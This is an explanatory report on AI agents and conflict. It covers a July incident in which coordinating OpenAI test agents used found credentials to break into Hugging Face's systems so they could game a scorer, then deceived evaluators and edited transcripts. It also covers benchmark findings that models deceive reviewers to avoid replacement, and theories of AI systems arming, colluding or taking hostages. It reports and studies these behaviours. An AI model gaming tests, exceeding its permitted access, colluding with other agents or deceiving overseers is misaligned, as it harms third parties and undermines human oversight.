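The behaviour began in May, during training. An agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. Others soon found such notes and added their own. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in a hacking test, but the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The company took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

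In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | An agent starts a message board, and more than 50 agents join within hours |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details on the internet and shares them |
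| 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds drop other work to join in |
| 12 | Many of the agents stop running, for reasons METR could not establish |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents, informs Hugging Face and stops the test |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

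About 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them joined in. The agents ran their own code in Hugging Face's live systems, downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data.

According to METR, about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though the test version had fewer safeguards.

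Hugging Face ended the attack a week before OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection only after an alarm on 19 July about agents inside its own systems.

### What the agents wanted

METR inferred the agents' motives mainly from the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they worked out the hidden text another way, but they expected the scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

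OpenAI had never set up this check. The agents attacked a company to get around it, when they could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get access to it, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier attempt could help an agent with either goal. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test.

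The agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part because the activity was malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would have meant manipulating a person. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. The agents often wrote about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from people.

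The evidence about motives is weaker than the counts of agents and messages. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though some of the attackers ran on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had lied. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments.

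### How close this came to war

For Goldstein, a war must be large-scale, violent, sustained and "fought for the sake of achieving some goal". He thinks a swarm of identical agents acting together could be a party to a war. The agents on the message board come fairly close to being such a swarm, but what they did was not a war.

The attack had a goal, and it was large in the number of agents involved but much smaller in the harm it did. It was not violent, as neither report describes any injury or physical destruction. The break-in was also short, lasting less than three days. However, agents remained active inside OpenAI's systems, and on 19 July some agents in a later test used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of an internal service.

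The agents also lacked the power that Goldstein's argument requires. Hugging Face could shut them out, and OpenAI could switch them off. The agents showed some strategic reasoning, since they tried to predict what the scorer would accept, but METR's account contains little sign that they saw people as opponents. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent took the error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

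An agent can act against people's interests without being their enemy. A thief who takes a painting harms the owner but usually has no wish to defeat them. Similarly, the agents harmed Hugging Face while trying to get information they expected to find there, and they would have had little reason to attack if they had found it somewhere else.

This indifference is not necessarily safer than hostility, because an AI seeking electricity or land could kill people who were in its way. But it does affect what might prevent an attack. A threat of retaliation would probably have done little to deter agents that expected to stop running when their test ended, whereas a solvable test would have removed much of their reason to cheat.

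### ConflictBench

*ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately sets AI systems against people, which the July test was not designed to do. In each of its 150 text-based scenarios, a model's survival or assigned task conflicts with people's interests. On each turn, the model reads a description of the situation, writes down its reasoning and chooses an action. It usually needs several actions to reach either outcome, and it has limited time.

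The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All are older than the models in the July attack. The table shows how often they consistently put people first in the text-only version.

| What conflicts with people's interests | Scenarios | Example | Average for the eight models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's survival, with lives in immediate danger | 51 | An industrial AI can prevent an explosion only by destroying itself | 82% | 75% and 90% |
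| The AI's assigned task | 47 | An AI must divide scarce electricity between industry and homes | 62% | 40% and 74% |
| The AI's survival, with a chance to deceive | 52 | A research AI can avoid replacement by hiding facts from an ethics review | 30% | 10% and 52% |

The models were much more willing to deceive people than to let them die. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to scenarios where deception seems unlikely to be discovered and nobody is in immediate danger.

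GPT-5 had the best average score, but it also helped write the scenarios and judged the results. Its judgements agreed with human ones in 89 of 100 sampled cases. GPT-5 also came first on a separate measure, whether the people in the scenario ended up better off. That measure needs no judge, so bias in its own favour cannot fully explain GPT-5's lead.

In a further experiment, the researchers took runs in which a model had saved people at a loss to itself, and gave it repeated chances to change its mind as that loss seemed to grow. GPT-5 changed its mind in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. When the researchers added short videos of the scene, GPT-4o's rate rose from 8 to 45 per cent. Each model had only about 30 to 45 such cases, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large.

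Such results may not reliably predict what a model would do outside a script. They depend heavily on the format of the test. In the older benchmark that supplied the dilemmas, the same models answered a single question about each one and put people first 85 to 93 per cent of the time. In the longer text games, they averaged 47 to 70 per cent. A model may also treat a dramatic story about an exploding factory as fiction. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are artificial, that a fixed list of actions may rule out other strategies, and that they did not test coordination between agents.

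The attack on Hugging Face depended on the agents inventing their own methods and working together, both of which ConflictBench leaves out. The agents also showed little of the self-preservation that the benchmark measures. Some risked failing their own tasks, or crashed their own runs, to gather information for the group. Good scores in the first row of the table would therefore have been little reassurance before July. The third row is more relevant, because the agents in July also tried to deceive an evaluator when nobody's life was at stake.

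### A party or a faulty tool?

One explanation of the July attack is that OpenAI gave faulty tools a badly designed test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its agents were breaking out of their test environments.

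The agents' lack of malice fits this explanation. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents.

But a badly designed test doesn't explain why so many agents took part in something they had described as out of bounds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The technical report traces part of the problem to training, where OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for solving a task by breaking into parts of the system they were not supposed to use. This behaviour became more common during one of the research model's training runs. The agents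 had apparently learned a goal OpenAI did not intend, which was to pass tests by whatever means worked.

The agents' organisation also makes them look like a party to a conflict. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others recruited volunteers for risky experiments. However, OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents, and they may have taken messages on the board as instructions, so their apparent loyalty to the group could partly be obedience to whoever asked.

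The July attack was exceptionally large, but AI agents have also cheated and communicated without authorisation in other incidents. According to The Decoder, METR said that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR's Hugging Face report adds that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and refers to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

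The two explanations are compatible. The broken test gave the agents a reason to cheat, and their training made them willing to attack a company to do it. The agents were at least close to being a party to the break-in under the rule that a party's own aims must explain the fighting. OpenAI wanted them to pass the test only by using the intended flaw, but the agents understood that limit and worked to get around it, which a malfunctioning tool would not have done.

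Future risk depends most on how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would do more serious harm in other circumstances. In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, the models were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. The company also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, there would have been about seven instead of 700. Seven agents might have achieved much less, but one agent alone found the login details and shared them.

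## Automated systems reacting to each other: the flash crash and "flash war"

The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on a message board. Automated systems can also do serious damage together when they belong to rivals, exchange no messages and have no goals of their own. Trading programs did this to the American stock market within minutes on 6 May 2010, and some analysts fear that the software of two rival armies could start a "flash war" in the same way.

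A flash war would be a conflict between humans, since each system would serve the government that deployed it. It is a borderline case because neither government would have chosen to fight, and much of the fighting might be over before people understood how it had started.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of the report's summary. The programs involved followed fixed rules and were much simpler than today's AI.

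Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number, which people partly handled themselves, had taken the company more than five hours.

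The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon held about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual limit, so their programs began selling too. Few other buyers were left, and the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the original program sell faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program set to sell 9 per cent of the volume raises its sales from 900 to 4,500, even if the extra trades bring in no new buyers.

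| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The mutual fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
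| 2:51 | The original program finishes |

The E-Mini lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. A safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of automatic orders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders can enter, change or cancel orders during such a pause, but no trades take place. Buyers returned during the pause. The original program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and it sold them as the price rose.

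The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms had built pauses into their own trading systems, and these took effect at different times. Berman (2010), then a senior adviser at the SEC, reports in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that firms told the agency their staff did not know whether the prices on their screens were real, so many stopped buying. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23 per cent one minute and 36 per cent the next. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders far from any realistic price.

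The Dow Jones index fell as low as 9.16 per cent below the previous day's close, according to Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC. It recovered most of that loss within the day. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

No program had to malfunction to cause the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before. The big sale was not the only cause. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of what long-term sellers as a group had sold since 2:32. Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, later admitted to creating artificial prices on several days, including the day of the crash, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

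### From an ambiguous move to a war

Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) examines how such weapons could cause catastrophic accidents. He has since compared the risk to the flash crash. He fears that opposing forces' systems could "become trapped in a cascade of escalating engagements" (quoted in Klare, *The Future of AI Is War*, The Nation, 2023).

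Suppose two navies, A and B, patrol the same strait with armed drones and defence software that may fire without asking anyone.

1. One of A's drones swerves towards a ship belonging to B, to avoid a fishing boat.
2. B's software classifies the move as a probable attack and shoots the drone down.
3. A's software registers an attack and fires at the ship's radar, which its rules allow in self-defence.
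4. B's software classifies the loss of the radar as the start of a larger assault and fires at A's launchers.

Both systems have followed their rules, and each government can truthfully say it was only responding. An officer at any step might have noticed the fishing boat. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people can also follow deliberately vague orders, such as to defend themselves but not start a war, and he doubts AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

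Armies might give up that safeguard to keep pace with an enemy. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s, because people are too slow to stop several at once. Scharre expects such automated fighting to spread, though he thinks it could take several decades to cover an entire front.

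### When the loop dies out and when it grows

Whether a small clash grows depends on how hard each side hits back. If side A answers any attack with *a* times as much force, and side B with *b* times as much, each full exchange multiplies the force by *ab*. After *n* exchanges, an attack of size 1 has grown or shrunk to size (*ab*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The clash dies out if *ab* is below 1 and grows if *ab* is above 1.

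| A's reply | B's reply | Product | Size of attack after 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 38 |

In the second row, A always hits back harder than it was hit, but B is restrained enough to end the fighting. In the third row, B still answers every attack with less force than it received, but the fighting grows anyway. A navy can't tell from its own settings alone whether it is safe, because the result also depends on its enemy's secret settings. EFF, an American digital rights group, warned in 2018 that interactions between opposing countries' military systems would be impossible to model for this sort of reason.

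Speed affects how long people have to stop the loop, but not whether it grows. If each exchange multiplies the force by 1.2, the force grows a thousandfold in 38 exchanges. At one exchange a day, that takes more than five weeks, which gives diplomats time to arrange a ceasefire, but at one exchange a second it takes 38 seconds.

In a real war, the product would fall as the sides ran out of weapons, and it might rise if early losses made them more willing to fire. Something similar happened in the crash, when falling prices drove away the buyers who could have stopped the fall, until the pause brought them back.

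A US government commission on AI and national security proposed "automated escalation tripwires" to interrupt such loops. If A's software needed a person's approval to continue after five exchanges, the attacks in the third row would stop at about 2.5 times their original size. This would work even if B had no tripwire, as long as B's software only responded to attacks. But if B's commanders used the pause to attack, A would lose ships while it waited for approval. That risk gives A a strong reason to set a high threshold or switch the tripwire off in a crisis.

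### How far the comparison with markets holds

The exchange could stop the crash because every E-Mini trade went through its computers. Opposing armies share no such system, and Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the fail-safes that regulators have installed in markets. A pause that only one army observes would be more like the trading firms' separate pauses, which made the crash in individual shares worse.

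Regulators also get a lot of practice with markets. After the crash, they introduced a five-minute pause for any large company's shares that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Berman reported that about a dozen companies' shares triggered it in the first few months, which showed officials what needed fixing. Armies rarely get to see how their software interacts with an enemy's before a war. They also can't reverse a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a trade made at a penny a share.

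Other differences make a flash war less likely than the comparison suggests. A trading program can sell thousands of contracts in a second, but ships and aircraft need time to move, missiles take minutes to arrive, and launchers have to be reloaded. People may therefore have time to intervene between exchanges, except in missile defence, cyberattacks and fighting at very close range. Opposing weapons are also usually out of each other's reach, while trading programs interact all day. This makes the danger greatest where rival forces already operate close together.

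The crash is good evidence that systems can cause a disaster together while each works as designed, but we can learn very little from it about how often armies would suffer one. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* acknowledges the worry that, with almost no history to learn from, researchers studying autonomous weapons in a crisis may mistake projections for data. It replies that defence planners have always had to make predictions.

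### Wargames with machines on both sides

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), published by the American research institute RAND, describes an early wargame on this problem. Human players managed a conventional conflict with both crewed and uncrewed forces, and could choose how autonomously their systems acted. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

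Some players gave their machines more or less freedom to show resolve. Giving them more freedom makes sense as a threat, since an enemy may be more careful around weapons that fire automatically, but it also removes the people who could stop a mistaken exchange. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting the signals involved in deterrence, especially attempts to de-escalate. If so, the enemy's software might not recognize that a navy was holding its fire to calm the situation.

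RAND called the study exploratory, and a single game can't show how often such escalation would happen. Machines in a wargame of this kind also follow rules set by its designers, so the result depends on what the designers believed about autonomous weapons.

Researchers can now simulate conflicts with AI systems on both sides. In Payne's nuclear game, language models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate attacks, the same error that starts the loop in the strait. In League and Dawson's border dispute, the models became violent only when one side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms, so how forcefully a system responds may depend heavily on the goal its owner gives it.

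League and Dawson also ran Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. An opponent could not have prevented the invasion by showing restraint. But both sets of games were turn-based, so they can't show what happens when systems act faster than people can follow.

### Opposed command systems, and who gives the last order

Klare extends the argument from weapons to the systems that command them. The Pentagon is building a network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to collect data from many sensors, identify targets and recommend weapons. In a 2020 test, army computers tracked simulated enemy forces and sent firing instructions to artillery, reportedly within 20 seconds. Russia opened a central command post in 2014, and China is said to be developing a similar network. In Klare's scenario, a clash between the United States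 and China leads the American system to order the bombardment of bases in China. China retaliates, and the American system responds with tactical nuclear weapons.

Klare's argument is weakest at its last step, which connects the network to nuclear weapons. He relies on General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said in 2020 that the network and the nuclear command system were "intertwined" and had to inform each other. Sharing information is a much smaller step than giving software the authority to launch. Klare also quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, calling the use of nuclear weapons "the ultimate human decision". Several nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have promised to leave that decision to humans.

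If they keep the promise, software could sink ships and kill thousands of people, but it could not start a nuclear war by itself. This is the best reply to Klare, and it makes a global catastrophe within minutes very unlikely. But it doesn't address the situation in which leaders would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), which summarises another RAND study, describes AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely and gives more weight to the danger that AI will encourage people to take terrible risks. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, illustrate this with a fictional flash war in which neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange themselves, and afterwards cannot say for certain what caused it.

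*The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried* (Klare, 2024) describes one way leaders could end up in that position. A swarm of drones that chooses its own tactics might destroy a communications site that the enemy uses for both conventional and nuclear forces. The enemy's leaders would then have to decide whether it was an accident or the start of a nuclear attack.

American officials say they will use such weapons only with adequate safeguards, including making drones return to base if they lose contact with their operators. Klare doubts that this would always work. Even if it did, it would not stop the exchange in the strait, because every drone could still be in contact with its operators while they reacted too slowly to intervene.

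## Conflict between advanced AI systems with their own goals

Unlike the software in a flash war, advanced AI systems with their own goals might fight each other on purpose. This has never happened, and it may seem unlikely because a war would destroy computers, power stations and other things both systems could use. Any system clever enough to fight a war should be able to foresee that.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton extends Fearon's explanation of war to advanced AI systems. The essay is part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), a series of posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni for researchers who want to prevent these conflicts. Clifton calls a conflict costly if every party would have preferred some other outcome. Rational systems can end up in a costly conflict because of private information or commitment problems, as in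 Fearon's account, or because they fail to coordinate. Clifton adds a few other cases that he considers implausible. Systems might also fight because at least one of them doesn't mind fighting.

### Secrets and promises

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both want the same data centres. A has a powerful cyberweapon, but B thinks A is bluffing and rejects its terms, so they fight. A could have proved its strength by showing B the weapon, but B would then have learned how to block it.

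AI systems may be able to solve this problem in a way that governments cannot. A and B could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report only what the two sides need for a deal, such as A's chance of winning. A could also agree to reveal the weapon only if B first committed not to use what it learned.

In some cases, AI systems would reveal their strength simply because they could prove it. The strongest would do so to get better terms. Rivals would then assume that any system that stayed silent was weaker, which would give the next strongest a reason to prove its strength too, and so on through the weaker systems.

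The second cause is a commitment problem. For example, A may attack B, which is growing more powerful, because A doubts that B will keep a deal later. Two AI systems might solve this by jointly building a successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty, then handing control to it, so that neither has to trust the other's future intentions.

Reading each other's code could also help AI systems cooperate. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, discuss games between programs that can read each other's code. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side might submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and attacks otherwise. If both do so, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a more aggressive program, because the other would then attack. Critch and Krueger add that open code can make some hostile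 outcomes stable too.

Two copies of the same model might cooperate without reading each other's code. Hammond and colleagues explain that a system that expects a near-identical opponent to make the same choice it does may cooperate, because it expects cooperation in return. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, and it is of little help to systems that think differently from each other.

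Clifton gives three reasons why these solutions might fail. Making a system easier to inspect could take time that a rival would use to get ahead. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or build trustworthy successors. And some systems may be so complex that only very expensive simulations could show when they would fight. A system could also show its rival a fake copy of itself. The most dangerous period may therefore come early, when AI systems can already do each other great harm but cannot yet prove much about themselves.

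Small improvements could even make matters worse, since a system that can make believable promises can also make believable threats.

### A commitment race

Even systems that know each other's strength and can keep any promise may fail to coordinate, because each may commit to a demand before it knows what the other has demanded.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. Each would have an even chance of winning a war, but the war would do damage worth 1 to each side, so each expects 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 from fighting. Any division of the prize would be better for both. Each system can either stay flexible or bind itself to fight unless it gets 0.8 of the prize, perhaps by rewriting its own code.

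| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A 0.5; B 0.5 | A 0.2; B 0.8 |
| A binds itself | A 0.8; B 0.2 | A −0.5; B −0.5 |

If A binds itself first and B sees this, B does best to accept 0.2. Going first is therefore worth 0.6 more than going second, so both have a reason to hurry. If both bind themselves before either sees the other do so, they go to war. This is a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both do this, they crash.

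If *q* is the probability that the other side binds itself, binding is worth 0.8(1 − *q*) − 0.5*q* and staying flexible is worth 0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*. Binding is better whenever *q* is below 0.3. Two systems that each think the other is more than 70 per cent likely to stay flexible will therefore both bind themselves and fight, although each made the best choice given its beliefs. If each binds itself with probability 0.3, neither can gain by changing its strategy, and they fight 9 per cent of the time.

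A more destructive war makes binding less attractive. If each side lost 4 from war instead of 1, binding would be better only if *q* were below 0.075. If both sides bound themselves with probability 0.075, they would fight about 0.6 per cent of the time.

Greater intelligence might not solve this problem. It could help a system predict its rival better, but if the system waits to be sure, the rival can act first. A greater ability to make commitments could also increase the danger. A human leader who has promised to fight can still back down at the last minute, but an AI that has rewritten its own code to guarantee that it will fight may be unable to.

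Clifton suggests that systems could add a fallback to their commitments, so that if their demands clash, they try another way of bargaining before they fight. If the fallback were an even split, both systems in the example could bind themselves and still get 0.5 each. But their fallbacks would need to be compatible, and the systems could race to commit to fallbacks too. Clifton therefore also wants the people who oversee early AI systems to discourage those systems from committing hastily.

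### Systems that don't mind fighting

A spiteful system values harm to its rival. An unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept less than it demanded. Clifton thinks extreme versions of either are unlikely, but milder versions also make peace harder.

Suppose two equally strong systems, A and B, would each lose 0.1 by fighting over a prize worth 1. Without spite, both prefer peace if A gets between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize. If each system counts a loss of 1 to its rival as a gain of 0.5 to itself, that range shrinks to between about 0.47 and 0.53, a third as wide. If each values its rival's losses as much as its own gains, no division leaves both better off than war.

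Greater intelligence wouldn't remove this cause of conflict, because it helps a system get what it wants but doesn't necessarily change what it wants. Developers could create spite by accident. If they keep whichever systems score highest relative to their opponents, a system can succeed by lowering its opponents' scores, even if its own score falls somewhat. Clifton recommends finding and removing training environments that reward this behavior.

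### Would AI systems arm themselves?

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to arm themselves. An AI that wants to change the whole world, or to survive for a long time, will come into conflict with others that have different plans. It therefore needs some way to defeat its makers, governments, and rival AI systems. Systems that refuse to arm lose to those that do. An AI also has to prepare for rivals that don't exist yet, so it may never consider it safe to disarm.

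Turchin and Denkenberger argue that even an AI that wants only to help people could come into conflict with other AI systems, because it would have to protect people from them. Two such AIs might disagree about what is best for people, or each might suspect the other of lying about its goals. They could then enter a cold war that neither wanted.

The danger is greatest when several systems of similar strength appear at about the same time. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within a year, about eight hours would separate the first from the second. They acknowledge that most AI teams are not trying to build general intelligence, and with ten teams the average gap would be about a month, which might be long enough for a fast-improving AI to stop the others.

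Their definition of militarisation is also very broad. It covers strategic preparation and any means of killing an opponent or changing its will without negotiation, so it could include disinformation as well as missiles. A tendency to militarise in this sense isn't necessarily a tendency to build weapons that endanger humanity.

The argument is also limited to AIs with vast goals. An AI that only wanted to run one port efficiently would have much less reason to fight the rest of the world. Turchin and Denkenberger set such systems aside because they would have little effect on global events.

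Even systems with vast goals might prefer a treaty. Weapons use up resources, so two systems that could inspect each other might both do better by limiting their weapons. If they did arm, they might use the weapons only to bargain. Turchin and Denkenberger mention both possibilities but don't estimate how likely either is. Their historical examples, such as the Soviet Union and the wars of Christian empires, come from human institutions that could not inspect each other's intentions the way AI systems might.

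A superintelligent AI might foresee the dangers of an arms race and still be unable to avoid one. Scientists warned of a nuclear arms race in 1945, but it happened anyway because no single country controlled the outcome. AI systems therefore have the strongest reason to arm when they are about equally powerful and cannot verify each other's promises.

### Bystanders, hostages and allies

A war between AI systems could kill everyone even if neither side wanted to harm people. Critch and Krueger consider a war that leaves the environment unfit for human life. They treat the warring systems together as one misaligned AI, which makes sense because human survival depends on their combined effect.

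According to Turchin and Denkenberger, much of the damage could be collateral. If an AI hides copies of itself in many places where people live, an enemy cannot target it precisely. The effects could also reach neutral countries, for example through a nuclear winter or a cyberweapon that spread out of control. Machines could survive some of this damage more easily than people, who need food and breathable air.

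Critch and Krueger suggest software that would detect violent relationships between AI systems and alert the developers, who could then recall the systems. They also suggest "peacekeeping" AI systems that would enforce a truce. But a peacekeeper powerful enough to stop a war between AI systems might also be able to threaten humanity.

Peace between AI systems could also be dangerous, because they might form a coalition that took power away from people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated in unwanted ways, though OpenAI had trained most of them to work with other agents.

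If an AI system values human life, a rival could also take people hostage and threaten to kill or torture them unless the system surrenders. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that even two AI systems that both value human life could do this to each other. A system with good goals might therefore put people in danger because its enemy knows that it wants to protect them.

The same authors discuss doomsday weapons, which would make everyone on Earth a hostage. If two AI systems each built one and set conditions that could not both be met, disaster would be certain, as when both drivers in a game of chicken throw away their steering wheels.

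One proposed defence against blackmail is a surrogate goal. Developers would train an AI to respond to a certain harmless threat exactly as it would to a threat against people. In Clifton's example, a blackmailer could then get the same concession by threatening to simulate clouds, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. This would work only if the blackmailer knew about the surrogate goal and had no separate reason to hurt people.

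AI systems might also seek human allies, because people control power stations, factories and armies, at least at first. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI that cooperates with its owners to have an early advantage over one that has to escape from its owners while improving itself. They think military projects are the most likely to form such partnerships. If two rival AI systems both had human allies, a war between them would also be a war between humans. The winning AI might turn on its allies once it no longer needed them.

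### Could rivalry protect people?

In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that people would be safer with several powerful AI systems than with one. If a single AI ruled the world and wanted to exterminate humanity, nobody could stop it. If there were several, some might protect people to keep a rival from gaining an advantage. Hostile systems might also be too busy fighting each other to attack people, who could then recover some of their strength.

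Wu thinks competition would help even if the systems wanted to serve humanity. An AI told to make people happy might decide to drug them all. If it ruled alone, nobody could correct the mistake. If it had competitors, they could limit its power and help repair the damage. If some systems were friendly and others hostile, people could ally with the friendly ones against the hostile ones.

The argument depends on Wu's assumption that no system can destroy or control the others. That assumption rules out a decisive victory, but not a stalemate that ruins the environment.

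Defence may also be harder than attack. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an AI that secretly prepares a highly contagious, lethal virus and then releases it. Other AI systems might not be able to save people in time, even if that were their goal.

Suppose each AI has the same small chance of trying to exterminate humanity, and its rivals stop a fraction *b* of such attempts. With *n* systems, the risk is about *n*(1 − *b*) times the risk from a single AI that nobody can stop. Two rivals are safer than one AI only if they stop more than half of the attempts, and ten are safer only if they stop more than 90 per cent. The calculation leaves out fear of punishment, which could reduce the number of attempts and so help Wu's case. It also leaves out the harm that the rivals might do by fighting each other.

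*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) warns that even two AI systems aligned with human interests might fight over slightly different goals or scarce resources. It also conjectures that the first system to start a confrontation could force others to react, setting off a cascade, but leaves a detailed analysis to future research.

Wu gives good reasons to fear a single AI that nobody can resist, but doesn't show that several AIs would keep each other peaceful. Critch and Krueger leave the question open. Powerful AI systems might be able to keep each other in check if researchers learn to manage the relationships between them. If those relationships prove too complicated, Critch and Krueger would recommend building at most one such system.

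### What experiments with AI agents have found

Researchers have tested some of these ideas on language models, although in games with very low stakes. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) studied whether enforceable contracts help agents with different interests cooperate. Two agents, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board. Each starts with 16 coloured chips and gives up one chip of the matching colour for every move. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing.

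Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. On 20 boards each agent could reach the goal alone, on 20 neither could, and on 40 only one, called Red, could. In one version of the game, the agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves and then break the promise. The researchers also let agents negotiate contracts before play, and the game enforced them.

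Suppose Blue needs Red to pay for one move. Red gets 70 points if it refuses and 65 if it helps, while Blue gets nothing without the help and 75 with it. Blue could promise Red 10 points in return, but without a contract Red has no guarantee of receiving them. With a contract, Red ends up with 75 points and Blue with 65, so both do better than if Red had refused.

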